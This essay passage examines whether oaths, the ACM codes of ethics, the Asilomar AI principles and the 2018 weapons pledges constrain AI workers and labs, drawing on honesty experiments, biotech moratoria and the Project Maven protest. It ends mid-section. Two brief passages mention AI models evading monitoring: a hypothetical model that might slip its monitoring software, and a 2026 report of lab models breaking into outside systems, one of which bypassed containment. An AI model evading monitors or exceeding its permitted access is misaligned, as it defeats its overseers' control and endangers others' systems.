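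In *The Banker's oath and financial advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2023) sent professional auditors to ask 201 Dutch financial advisers for advice in situations where the bank's interests conflicted with the client's. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor mentioned the bankers' oath before asking for advice. Weitzel and Kirchler wrote in an earlier version of the paper that Dutch regulators had expected the oath to have a stronger effect.

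This is probably the most relevant experiment for AI, because it involved real professionals whose employer stood to lose from their honesty. But all Dutch advisers have to swear the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of reminding them of it, not the effect of swearing it. We also can't tell from the experiment what the advisers were thinking. Some may have remembered their promise, while others may have thought that a client who mentioned the oath might complain.

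The main evidence for doctors is a survey answered by 1,032 practising American physicians, which Antiel, Curlin and colleagues (2011) reported in *The impact of medical school oaths and other professional codes of ethics*. Nearly 80% had taken part in an oath ceremony at medical school, but only 26% said that the oath strongly influenced their practice (*Medical oaths less of a moral compass for physicians*, 2011). By comparison, 90% credited their own sense of right and wrong, and 16% mentioned the American Medical Association's code of ethics (Becker's ASC, *Just 26% of Physicians Say Hippocratic Oath Strongly Influences Their Decisions*).

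The survey cannot show whether the medical oath has much effect. A doctor who fully absorbed the oath as a student might well experience it, twenty years later, as a personal sense of right and wrong, and so give the same answer as a doctor on whom the ceremony made no impression.

An online poll by Medscape, a website for doctors, found more support for the oath. Most of the more than 2,600 doctors and students who responded wanted to keep it, and 81% of the doctors called it very or somewhat meaningful, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Hippocratic Oath*. However, people who care about the oath were probably more likely to respond, and doctors can find it meaningful without acting on it.

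The evidence is more direct on reporting a colleague, a duty that AI oaths mostly leave out. In a 2007 survey summarised in the Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature*, 45% of doctors who had known of an impaired or incompetent physician in the previous three years admitted that they had failed at least once to report the person. This happened even though medicine has oaths, a code and licensing boards.

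### Why an oath might work

The simplest explanation is that an oath reminds people of a rule just as they are about to break it. In the large trial, people who swore immediately before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, while those who swore before the sorting task declared 85.0%. The delay of a few minutes cut the oath's benefit, measured against having no oath, roughly in half, though Zickfeld and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter much. The Dutch advisers also responded to a reminder at the moment of choice. If an oath is only a reminder, a notice on the wall may work as well. The trial can't rule this out because it did not compare an oath with the same words minus the commitment.

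Another explanation is that most people want to profit from a lie and still think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse. A precise promise takes away those excuses. This would explain why naming the exact act helped, but the theory doesn't easily explain why direct appeals to character had so little effect.

People might also keep a public promise because they would be embarrassed to break it in front of those who heard it. This is the purpose of a ceremony, but the online experiments barely test it because the participants were anonymous. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to trust and reputation might work better where other people are watching.

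But the people watching may be colleagues who want the promise broken. *Committed Dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues) reviewed 91 articles and found that feeling committed to other people or a group made participants slightly less honest, by about 0.2 on a scale similar to *d*. This result is uncertain, because the seven experiments of 2023 found no clear effect of commitment to a partner. If it is right, loyalty to a close-knit team could cancel most of an oath's effect.

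Finally, people may keep a promise because they fear punishment, but oaths can work without that fear. They had some effect in the large trial, even though participants faced no penalty. Peer and colleagues asked participants whether they had worried that the researchers would reject their work for cheating, and the answers were much the same whichever form of pledge people had made. The comparison included only people who had made a pledge, so making any pledge might still make people more afraid of punishment.

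### From a private lie to a refused order

We can learn very little from experiments with small payments about whether people would keep a promise when they could lose a house or a visa. Participants in the large trial earned 49p on average, so someone who reported no income would have gained about 17p. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Peer and colleagues, who also used small payments, acknowledge that their results may not apply when much more is at stake.

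The delays between pledge and test were also short. In one experiment by Peer and colleagues, 1,505 people reported how many puzzles they had solved, watched a five-minute video and then did more puzzles. Those who had typed out a pledge still claimed far fewer solutions after the video than people who had made no pledge. But the effect wore off among those who had only ticked a box, and by the last few puzzles they were claiming almost as many as people who had made no pledge. Repeating the pledge after the video strengthened its effect on this group. An engineer who recites an oath at graduation may not face a serious test of it for ten years. The Canadian engineers' iron ring is a sensible answer to this problem because they wear it every day, so the reminder does not depend on their memory of a ceremony.

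Participants in the experiments could also easily tell what keeping the promise required, because they saw a true figure and either reported it or didn't. Most AI oaths ask people to prevent harm or serve humanity, and an engineer can sincerely disagree with a manager about whether a project does either. IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), which draws on the large trial, advises companies to avoid general pledges and name the exact behaviour they want. By that standard, a promise never to work on autonomous weapons is more likely to change behaviour than a promise to practise responsibly.

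Perhaps the most important difference is who wants the promise kept. In the games, the researchers who asked for the oath also wanted honesty, so participants could please them by keeping it. An engineer who keeps an oath by refusing an order has to disappoint a manager, and possibly a whole team. The refusal also may not stop the work, whereas deciding not to lie prevents the lie. Even if an oath persuaded thirteen more engineers in every hundred to refuse, matching the best wording's effect on lying, the company could still give the work to the others.

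## What does the ACM code require, and does anyone enforce it?

Unlike the AI oaths, the ACM's code of ethics has a committee that can punish members who break it. Members agree to follow the code whenever they renew. *New role* (Crick, 2026) reports that the association had 103,009 members in the 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States.

The ACM adopted a code in 1972 and rewrote it in 1992. *Making a Positive Impact*, a Communications of the ACM article by the leaders of the next revision, explains that the 1992 version changed the code's main purpose from monitoring members to educating them. By 2016 the ACM's ethics committee was receiving many questions about AI and robotics, and it set up an international task force to update the code. The task force published three drafts, and the ACM's governing council adopted the final version in June 2018.

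The drafters strengthened the duty to the public in one place and softened it in another. They changed the public good from "a central concern" of computing work in the first draft to "the central concern" in the final version. The third draft, which ACM (2017) published with notes, opened by saying that computing professionals "must always support the public good", but the final version opens by saying that they "should reflect upon the wider impacts of their work". The 2018 text, which predates ChatGPT, still appears to be current.

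### When the code conflicts with an employer's orders

The ACM code (ACM, 2018) makes the public good "the paramount consideration" when principles conflict and gives an employer's interests no comparable status. However, managers can usually argue that their product serves the public too, so the clause helps an engineer most when the harm is obvious to everyone.

Members must avoid harm, but they may cause it intentionally if they make sure it is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. The booklet gives the example of an imaginary security team that writes a destructive program to shut down a web host used by criminals. According to the booklet, the attack can be consistent with the code if the team takes care to protect the host's innocent customers. By the same reasoning, an engineer who thought a lethal autonomous weapon was justified could help build it without breaking the code.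 Signers of the 2018 weapons pledge promised to refuse such work whatever the justification.

The duty to report is broader than in the 1992 version, which covered only serious damage. Members must now report any sign that a system could cause harm. If the people in charge do nothing to reduce the risk, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, though the drafters warn that misguided reports can also do harm. They do not explain when it becomes necessary, so an engineer can nearly always stay silent and claim to have kept the code, but can't be sure that the ACM would agree with a decision to speak out.

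Members should also protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". A researcher who believed a lab was hiding a dangerous test result could cite this clause to justify telling a regulator, but probably not a journalist.

The code requires members to follow their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They should consider challenging an unethical policy through existing channels before they break it, and anyone who does break it must "accept responsibility for that action".

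One clause on machine learning says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers must reassess them frequently while the system is in use, "or it should not be deployed". In the example from the discussion of Suskind's oath, an engineer works at a lab that sees a one-in-twenty chance that a new model could evade its monitoring software. Under the ACM code, the engineer would have to report the risk, but the lab could go ahead if it kept reassessing the model. Because the clause covers deployment and not training, it gives the engineer no clear reason to refuse to train the model.

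The code's clause on competence makes a professional's own ethical judgement "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". This comes close to a right to refuse work, but the employer has never agreed to it.

### The software engineering code

The ACM has a second code, published in 1999 with the IEEE Computer Society. It covers software engineers and deals more directly with employers. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the drafters began with duties concerning the product but moved the public to first place to show the order in which engineers should consider their obligations. The IEEE, the engineering society to which the Computer Society belongs, has a similar rule in its own code. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reported that members must "hold paramount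 the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

| Possible conflict | ACM code (2018) | Software engineering code (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's interests against the public's | The public good is paramount | Serve the employer only in ways consistent with the public interest |
| A dangerous product | Report the risk; whistleblowing may be necessary | Approve software only with good grounds for thinking it safe; disclose dangers |
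| Confidential information | Protect it, but evidence of wrongdoing may go to the authorities | Protect it where this is consistent with the public interest and the law |
| An unethical assignment | The engineer's ethical judgement is the final guide | Managers must not ask for anything that breaks the code |
| An employee who objects | No specific protection | Managers must not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns |

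The full text on the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page also tells engineers to make their commitment to the code known to employers and to avoid businesses that conflict with it. The duties of managers are probably the most useful part, because an engineer can refuse an order much more easily if the manager has also promised not to give it. But these duties fall on individual managers, not on companies, and apply only "as appropriate". The 1999 code also has no complaints procedure or penalties.

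### How the ACM handles complaints

Enforcement of the main code starts with a complaint about a member. Under the procedure the ACM used in August 2022, the person complaining must identify the clause the member allegedly broke, normally within 180 days. The chair of the ethics committee can dismiss the complaint at their discretion. Otherwise, the ACM can either offer the member a way to settle the matter or begin an inquiry, in which staff or committee members interview people and examine documents.

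If the chair finds a violation and the member disputes the penalty, the case can go to the ACM's council, where at least three quarters of all council members must vote for any penalty. Penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from publishing with the ACM, suspension and expulsion.

This procedure is poorly suited to disputes between an engineer and an employer. It doesn't provide for complaints about a company. The ACM may also decline a case if another organisation has a greater interest in it, or if it is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. A serious dispute about a frontier model would often meet one of those conditions. The ACM also expects everyone involved to keep the proceedings confidential, and it may treat a breach as a violation of the code. Members who took a complaint about a dangerous system to the ACM would therefore find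 it harder to tell the public about the complaint.

Few people file complaints under the code. The ACM has received five to ten a year since 2018, and only two to five of them were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). That is at most one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. The publications board, which handles plagiarism and other misconduct in research papers, received about 100 complaints. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new publication complaints for the 2025 financial year.

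The best-known case under the code was also about research papers. In June 2021 the council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, and banned him from publishing with the ACM until 2036. Investigators found that he undermined peer review at three or more conferences. He gave his graduate student the names and scores of the reviewers of the student's own paper, and had the student write comments for the reviewers to post as their own. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, he also pressured the student to publish after the student warned that the results might be wrong or falsified. The ACM punished other members of the group that manipulated reviews, but named only Li.

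The ACM rarely comments on cases, so it may have privately disciplined someone for building a harmful product. But no public case appears to involve an engineer who followed a harmful order from an employer. The secrecy also makes the code less useful as a guide, because engineers can't look up past decisions to learn what "ethically justified" means in practice. In 2023 an ACM committee proposed sharing more information about serious cases, mostly with the leaders of affected research communities. A law firm warned that the risk of a defamation claim would be "significant".

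Expulsion would be a serious loss for an academic who needs to publish in the ACM's journals and conferences. It would matter much less to an engineer at a frontier lab, who can train models without being a member. Even a researcher who wants to publish has alternatives, because other organisations run NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The ACM has sometimes notified a member's employer as part of a sanction. That could frighten someone who cheated without the employer's knowledge, but not an engineer whose employer ordered the work.

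Other computing societies have much the same limits. The Australian Computer Society lets anyone complain about a member, and its disciplinary committee can impose sanctions, according to its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*. The society was reviewing its code in 2026. The Association for Computational Linguistics, many of whose members work on language models, has an ethics committee. The committee's recent work included updating a reading list and tutorial material, helping to choose social impact award winners and advising on a licence for a collection of peer reviews, according to the association's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026). This work may help researchers, but it doesn't put pressure on their employers.

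### Does reading the code change decisions?

Even without enforcement, a code could influence people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The students received extra credit, and the professionals were recruited through a survey company and had at least five years' experience.

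Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The dilemmas covered topics such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and the duty to report a problem, and most came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum.

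One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an official test. The Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, the next step the ACM code suggests when leaders fail to act. In the experiment, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

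McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven vignettes, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded the two students whose tracked use of the website showed they had barely looked at the material. In a statement from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said that having people review the code "did not appear to influence their responses".

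The code may still have an effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, a question that divided them evenly would have needed a gap of nearly twenty percentage points between the groups for the difference to be significant. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of the best-worded honesty oath. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a vaguer appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all.

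The effect of one brief reading is also little evidence of how a code affects people who study it for years or work among colleagues who take it seriously. Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite an earlier study of computer misuse by information systems staff, in which codes had little effect and people's readiness to deny responsibility mattered more. That finding is discouraging for work on AI models, where hundreds of people share the responsibility.

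On the other hand, participants could give the ethical answer without risking their salary or a manager's anger, and people often imagine they would behave better than they would. If a code has little influence under those conditions, it probably has less when an employer is pressing for the opposite answer.

The news may have had more influence than the code. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story was willing to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 were. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from well-known scandals than from principles. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study cannot show whether the same was true of experienced developers.

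### The case for a code that is rarely enforced

Defenders can reply that expulsions are the wrong measure of the code, because the ACM has put education before monitoring since 1992. Its booklet presents the code as a way to notice people whom a project might affect. It includes case studies in which readers practise working out who has a stake in a decision, which principles apply, what else the professional could do and whether the action was justified. An engineer who has practised this may recognise a problem early, when it is still easy to fix and nobody has to refuse to do anything.

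The benefit depends on people knowing about the code. Its drafters acknowledged that a code on "an unvisited website" has "little influence". Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment already knew that the ACM had a code, and the share was similar among the students (24 of 63).

A code also gives colleagues a shared vocabulary. A manager can easily dismiss an engineer who says "this feels wrong," but the team can check a claim like "nobody can reliably predict the risks of this system, and we have no plan to reassess them." The manager can reply in the same terms that the lab has scheduled monthly reassessments. They may still disagree about whether that is enough, but they are now arguing about safety measures.

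Finally, a dissenter can cite the code. Its drafters hoped it would encourage professionals to "resist pressure to act unethically", and the preamble to the software engineering code describes that code as a foundation that individuals and teams can appeal to. The ACM code is better suited to this than any of the AI oaths because it represents an association of more than 100,000 people rather than one author's views. But citing it can only persuade, and a manager who has never joined the ACM can ignore it. The ACM also has no power to protect the engineer who cited it.

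That would change if an employer adopted a code as its own policy. ACM (2018) reported that technology companies around the world had adopted its code, although a company can do so without giving staff any way to enforce it. The software engineering code would commit an employer to more, because a frontier lab that wrote it into its employment contracts would be promising that managers would not order staff to break the code or punish them for raising ethical concerns. Staff could then cite the company's promise as well as their own.

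## What became of the Asilomar AI principles?

The Asilomar AI principles have no committee and no penalties. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Many of the people who would run the AI industry a decade later attended, so this group was probably the best placed to agree not to race. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) records that the attendees included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, one of the conference's sponsors.

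The organisers began with published reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI. They condensed the reports' proposals into a list of principles, then surveyed the attendees and revised the list before the conference. There, small groups suggested changes and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them backed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

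Such a high threshold favours wording that people can read in different ways. One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with it but worried that it implied superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought distracted from problems such as job losses. Another signer, Roman Yampolskiy, took it to mean that researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. An attendee wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the meeting was very good at creating common knowledge that everyone valued safety research, whether or not they really agreed.

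The principles now have 5,720 signers, among them Hassabis, Musk and Jeff Dean. Belfield's figure of several thousand AI researchers seems too high. A 2023 California resolution, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), lists the totals as 1,797 researchers and 3,923 other signers.

### What the principles ask of an employer

Five of the 23 principles most directly concern what a company may do. The wording below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). "Superintelligence" here means AI that far exceeds human ability.

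| Principle | Wording | What a company could do without clearly breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Race as fast as it can, if it considers its own standards adequate |
| Responsibility | Designers and builders are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of advanced AI | Overrule staff who object, because a stakeholder has no veto |
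| AI arms race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" | Build such weapons and argue that they deter rivals |
| Self-improvement | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures" | Build one and decide for itself which measures are strict |
| Common good | Superintelligence should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization" | Try to build it first, on the grounds that a rival would use it worse |

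The responsibility principle is the most useful to an employee, because it rules out the excuse that engineers only build what they are told to. It gives them "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape how people use their work. But an engineer could cite it as a reason either to resign or to stay on the project and try to influence that use.

### Who has used them?

California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018. Its resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), supported them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The state senate passed it unanimously, but it placed no duties on anyone. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

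Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement five years later. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the new resolution "virtually identical" to the first. The analysis also said the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. The assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none. The last step listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is the resolution's referral to a senate committee. Politicians of both parties could vote for the principles without upsetting any company, which helps explain the margins.

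No company or signer appears to have publicly cited the principles as a reason for cancelling, delaying or refusing anything. GoodAI, a Czech company whose founder signed them, ran workshops on how to avoid an AI race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who described one workshop for the company, hoped for a solution but thought they might get only proposals that moved "a few steps closer" to one. The workshops were a serious attempt at the problem, but GoodAI did not have to give up a product to hold them.

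In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. This promise is much more specific than anything in the Asilomar principles, which the charter doesn't cite. OpenAI has apparently never acted on it.

### Race avoidance and the companies that raced

Some attendees doubted from the start that the race-avoidance principle would hold. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collects their reactions and those of other experts. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be hard to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called cutting corners on safety an act of selfishness. Musk instead said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor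 who raced would otherwise crush them.

If Greene was right, a principle that made corner-cutting shameful might be enough. Musk's view implied that a company that held back alone would lose, so any promise would have to bind all the competitors at once. The companies, including Musk's own, have mostly behaved as he expected.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter, reprinted by EMSNow as *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". It said that "this level of planning and management is not happening" and that labs were in an "out-of-control race". This was the most prominent attempt to hold companies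 to the principles, and no major lab paused in response.

Musk was among the prominent signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. He had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out. When he launched it publicly that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. Altman did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months after the letter, he and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for a pause, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

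However, the principle forbids cutting corners, and a company can move fast without doing that. The evidence on safety standards is more mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and researchers at rival labs objected publicly. Musk's argument about competitors became OpenAI policy in April 2025, when the company revised its safety framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise.

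The labs have also cooperated. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up a joint safety body in July 2023. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. This comes close to following the race-avoidance principle, but neither company gave the other any power to delay a release.

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) says OpenAI reported that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. On September 29, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first of these break-ins, and that the executives had dismissed them. If that report is right,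 this is the corner-cutting that the principle was meant to prevent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the story broke while Altman was on stage presenting products designed to act more independently. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he saw financial pressure as part of the problem.

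Blue and Hogan argue that the AI principles need critical examination, partly because so many of their signers are wealthy and powerful. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described the race among a handful of AI companies as "barely controlled", with only financial and physical limits.

### The moratorium of 1974 and 1975

The same venue had hosted a famous 1975 meeting about the limits of biotechnology, as GeekWire pointed out when the AI principles appeared. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, raised hopes of new medicines, but some researchers feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

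In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Some of the signers were leaders in the technique, so they were delaying their own work too. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium.

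It probably helped that few laboratories could do these experiments and that their leaders knew one another. They also depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, one of the eleven, had developed a ring of bacterial DNA that others needed, and he sent it only to researchers who agreed not to use it for specified dangerous experiments. A biologist who ignored the moratorium risked losing the respect of colleagues and the materials needed to continue.

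The moratorium also lasted only about seven months, so it doesn't show that scientists would have given up the research for good. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to let most of the research resume under safety precautions that became stricter as the risk of an experiment rose. For the riskiest permitted work, researchers would need specially sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

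The agreement had lasting force because research funding came to depend on it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976. Universities that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them or risk losing it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients overseas, and he later lost federal research grants.

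The NIH could not impose its rules on private companies in the same way, although many chose to follow them. Berg later said that scientists at publicly funded institutions should lead such efforts early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By 2017, companies already employed many of the leading AI researchers.

Blue and Hogan note that people often cite the 1975 meeting as a successful way of "promoting expert consensus and containing public controversy". Containing controversy is not obviously a good thing. The scientists mostly discussed laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and the public had little say. These are good reasons not to make policy this way, but the meeting is still one of the clearest cases of scientists stopping work they wanted to do.

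### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried something similar with mirror life. Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

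In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be dangerous, and asked funders not to support such work. Some of the scientists had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one but gave up that line of research after studying the risks, which was more than the AI principles required of anyone.

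Nobody has yet tested this restraint very hard. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and there is no large market for one. But mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs, and the 38 scientists did not want to ban them. Researchers already disagree about how far towards a complete mirror cell they can safely go. The commitment will be much harder to keep if an experiment just beyond the limit turns out to be profitable.

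Both groups of biologists named particular experiments, so a colleague or funder could tell whether someone had run them. The people at Asilomar in 2017 also formed a small community, but they endorsed aims that each company could interpret for itself. More importantly, the biologists' funders did not need to win a race. A frontier lab gets its money from investors and customers, who may reward it for moving faster, and it does not depend on grants that a safety-minded funder could withhold. Even a precise version of the race-avoidance principle would have needed some other body with the power to penalize companies that broke it.

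On September 29, 2026, Musk, Amodei and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that their companies agreed to monitor the most capable models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. These commitments are more specific than the Asilomar principles, since it is easy to tell whether a company has an outside auditor, though Deutscher observes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord creates no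 new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

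## What did the promises of 2018 against AI weapons commit anyone to?

People who endorsed the Asilomar principles agreed that the world should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, but they did not promise to refuse any work. Google did promise to refuse some work in June 2018, after a revolt by its own staff, and about 2,400 individuals made a similar promise the following month.

### The revolt over Project Maven

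The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google joined that September through a contractor, ECS Federal, and supplied software that labelled buildings and other objects so that Air Force analysts could pick out targets. Google said that the uses were "non-offensive" and that people reviewed the images the software flagged.

Some of the first resistance came early in 2018, when nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines and that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature after hearing their objections, according to one source in Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Colleagues called the engineers the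 "Group of Nine", and current and former employees said their refusal helped set off the wider protest.

Most staff outside the cloud division learned about Maven only in February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. Employees wrote a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the project (reprinted by Global News). Belfield put the number of signers at about 3,000, but by June it had passed 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff. More than 90 academics published their own letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

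About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) reported that some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, while others worried about losing users' trust or thought that executives had stopped listening to staff. One said that leaving was "the strongest possible statement I could take against this."

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would let its Maven contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Six days later Google published a set of AI principles that excluded weapons. The company said it would not have bid for Maven if the principles had existed earlier, according to the NZ Herald.

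### Did the protest cause the change?

Google probably left Maven mainly because of the protest. Executives had wanted to stay and had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept (2018) reported, although they had told staff it was a $9 million contract. Greene had defended the project to employees in the spring. By June she was telling them that Google would not choose to pursue it today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). That backlash also included bad press and criticism from academics, so her remark does not show how much the staff achieved on their own.

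The Group of Nine succeeded even though the air gap was not especially difficult to build. Google could easily have given the job to other engineers, but it postponed the work. This fits Turner's view that a few influential people can matter more than a long list of names, but it suggests that their influence may come as much from their standing among colleagues as from rare skills.

As far as the public record shows, none of these people was keeping an earlier promise about weapons. Google's principles and the weapons pledge both came after the protest. So in the best-known case of AI workers changing an employer's decision, they did it without a pledge.

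They also got less than they had asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working on Maven until the contract ended. They wanted a policy against all military work, but Google announced that it would continue to work with armed forces on things like cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

### Who took over the work?

According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended, with another company maintaining them. That work stopped when Apple bought the company in early 2020. Google also let a successor, which it did not name, run some of the Maven work on Google's basic cloud service, according to a Google executive's email obtained by The Intercept (2019). Google's internal ethics review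 had approved the arrangement.

Other large companies worked on Project Maven after Google abandoned it. Contract records described in Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* show that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in. Jack Poulson, who found those records, doubts that any one company simply replaced Google. He notes in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that public records do not make clear what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, became Maven's main industry partner and that the ceiling on its contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. ECS Federal, the contractor through which Google had worked, had supported Maven since 2017 and remained its main support contractor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI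 Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*.

The protesters could reply that they had asked Google to stop, and it did. Many of them objected to doing the work themselves, and Google's decision to stop met that objection no matter who did the work next. But anyone who hoped to keep AI out of drone targeting failed. By 2022 American officers were using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in a single day.

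After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the protest had not delayed putting AI on military drone feeds. Nobody can check this claim, but other companies had kept working on Maven, and more than half of its early detections were wrong. Still, he was right that a refusal can also do harm if the technology would have made soldiers more accurate.

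### What Google promised

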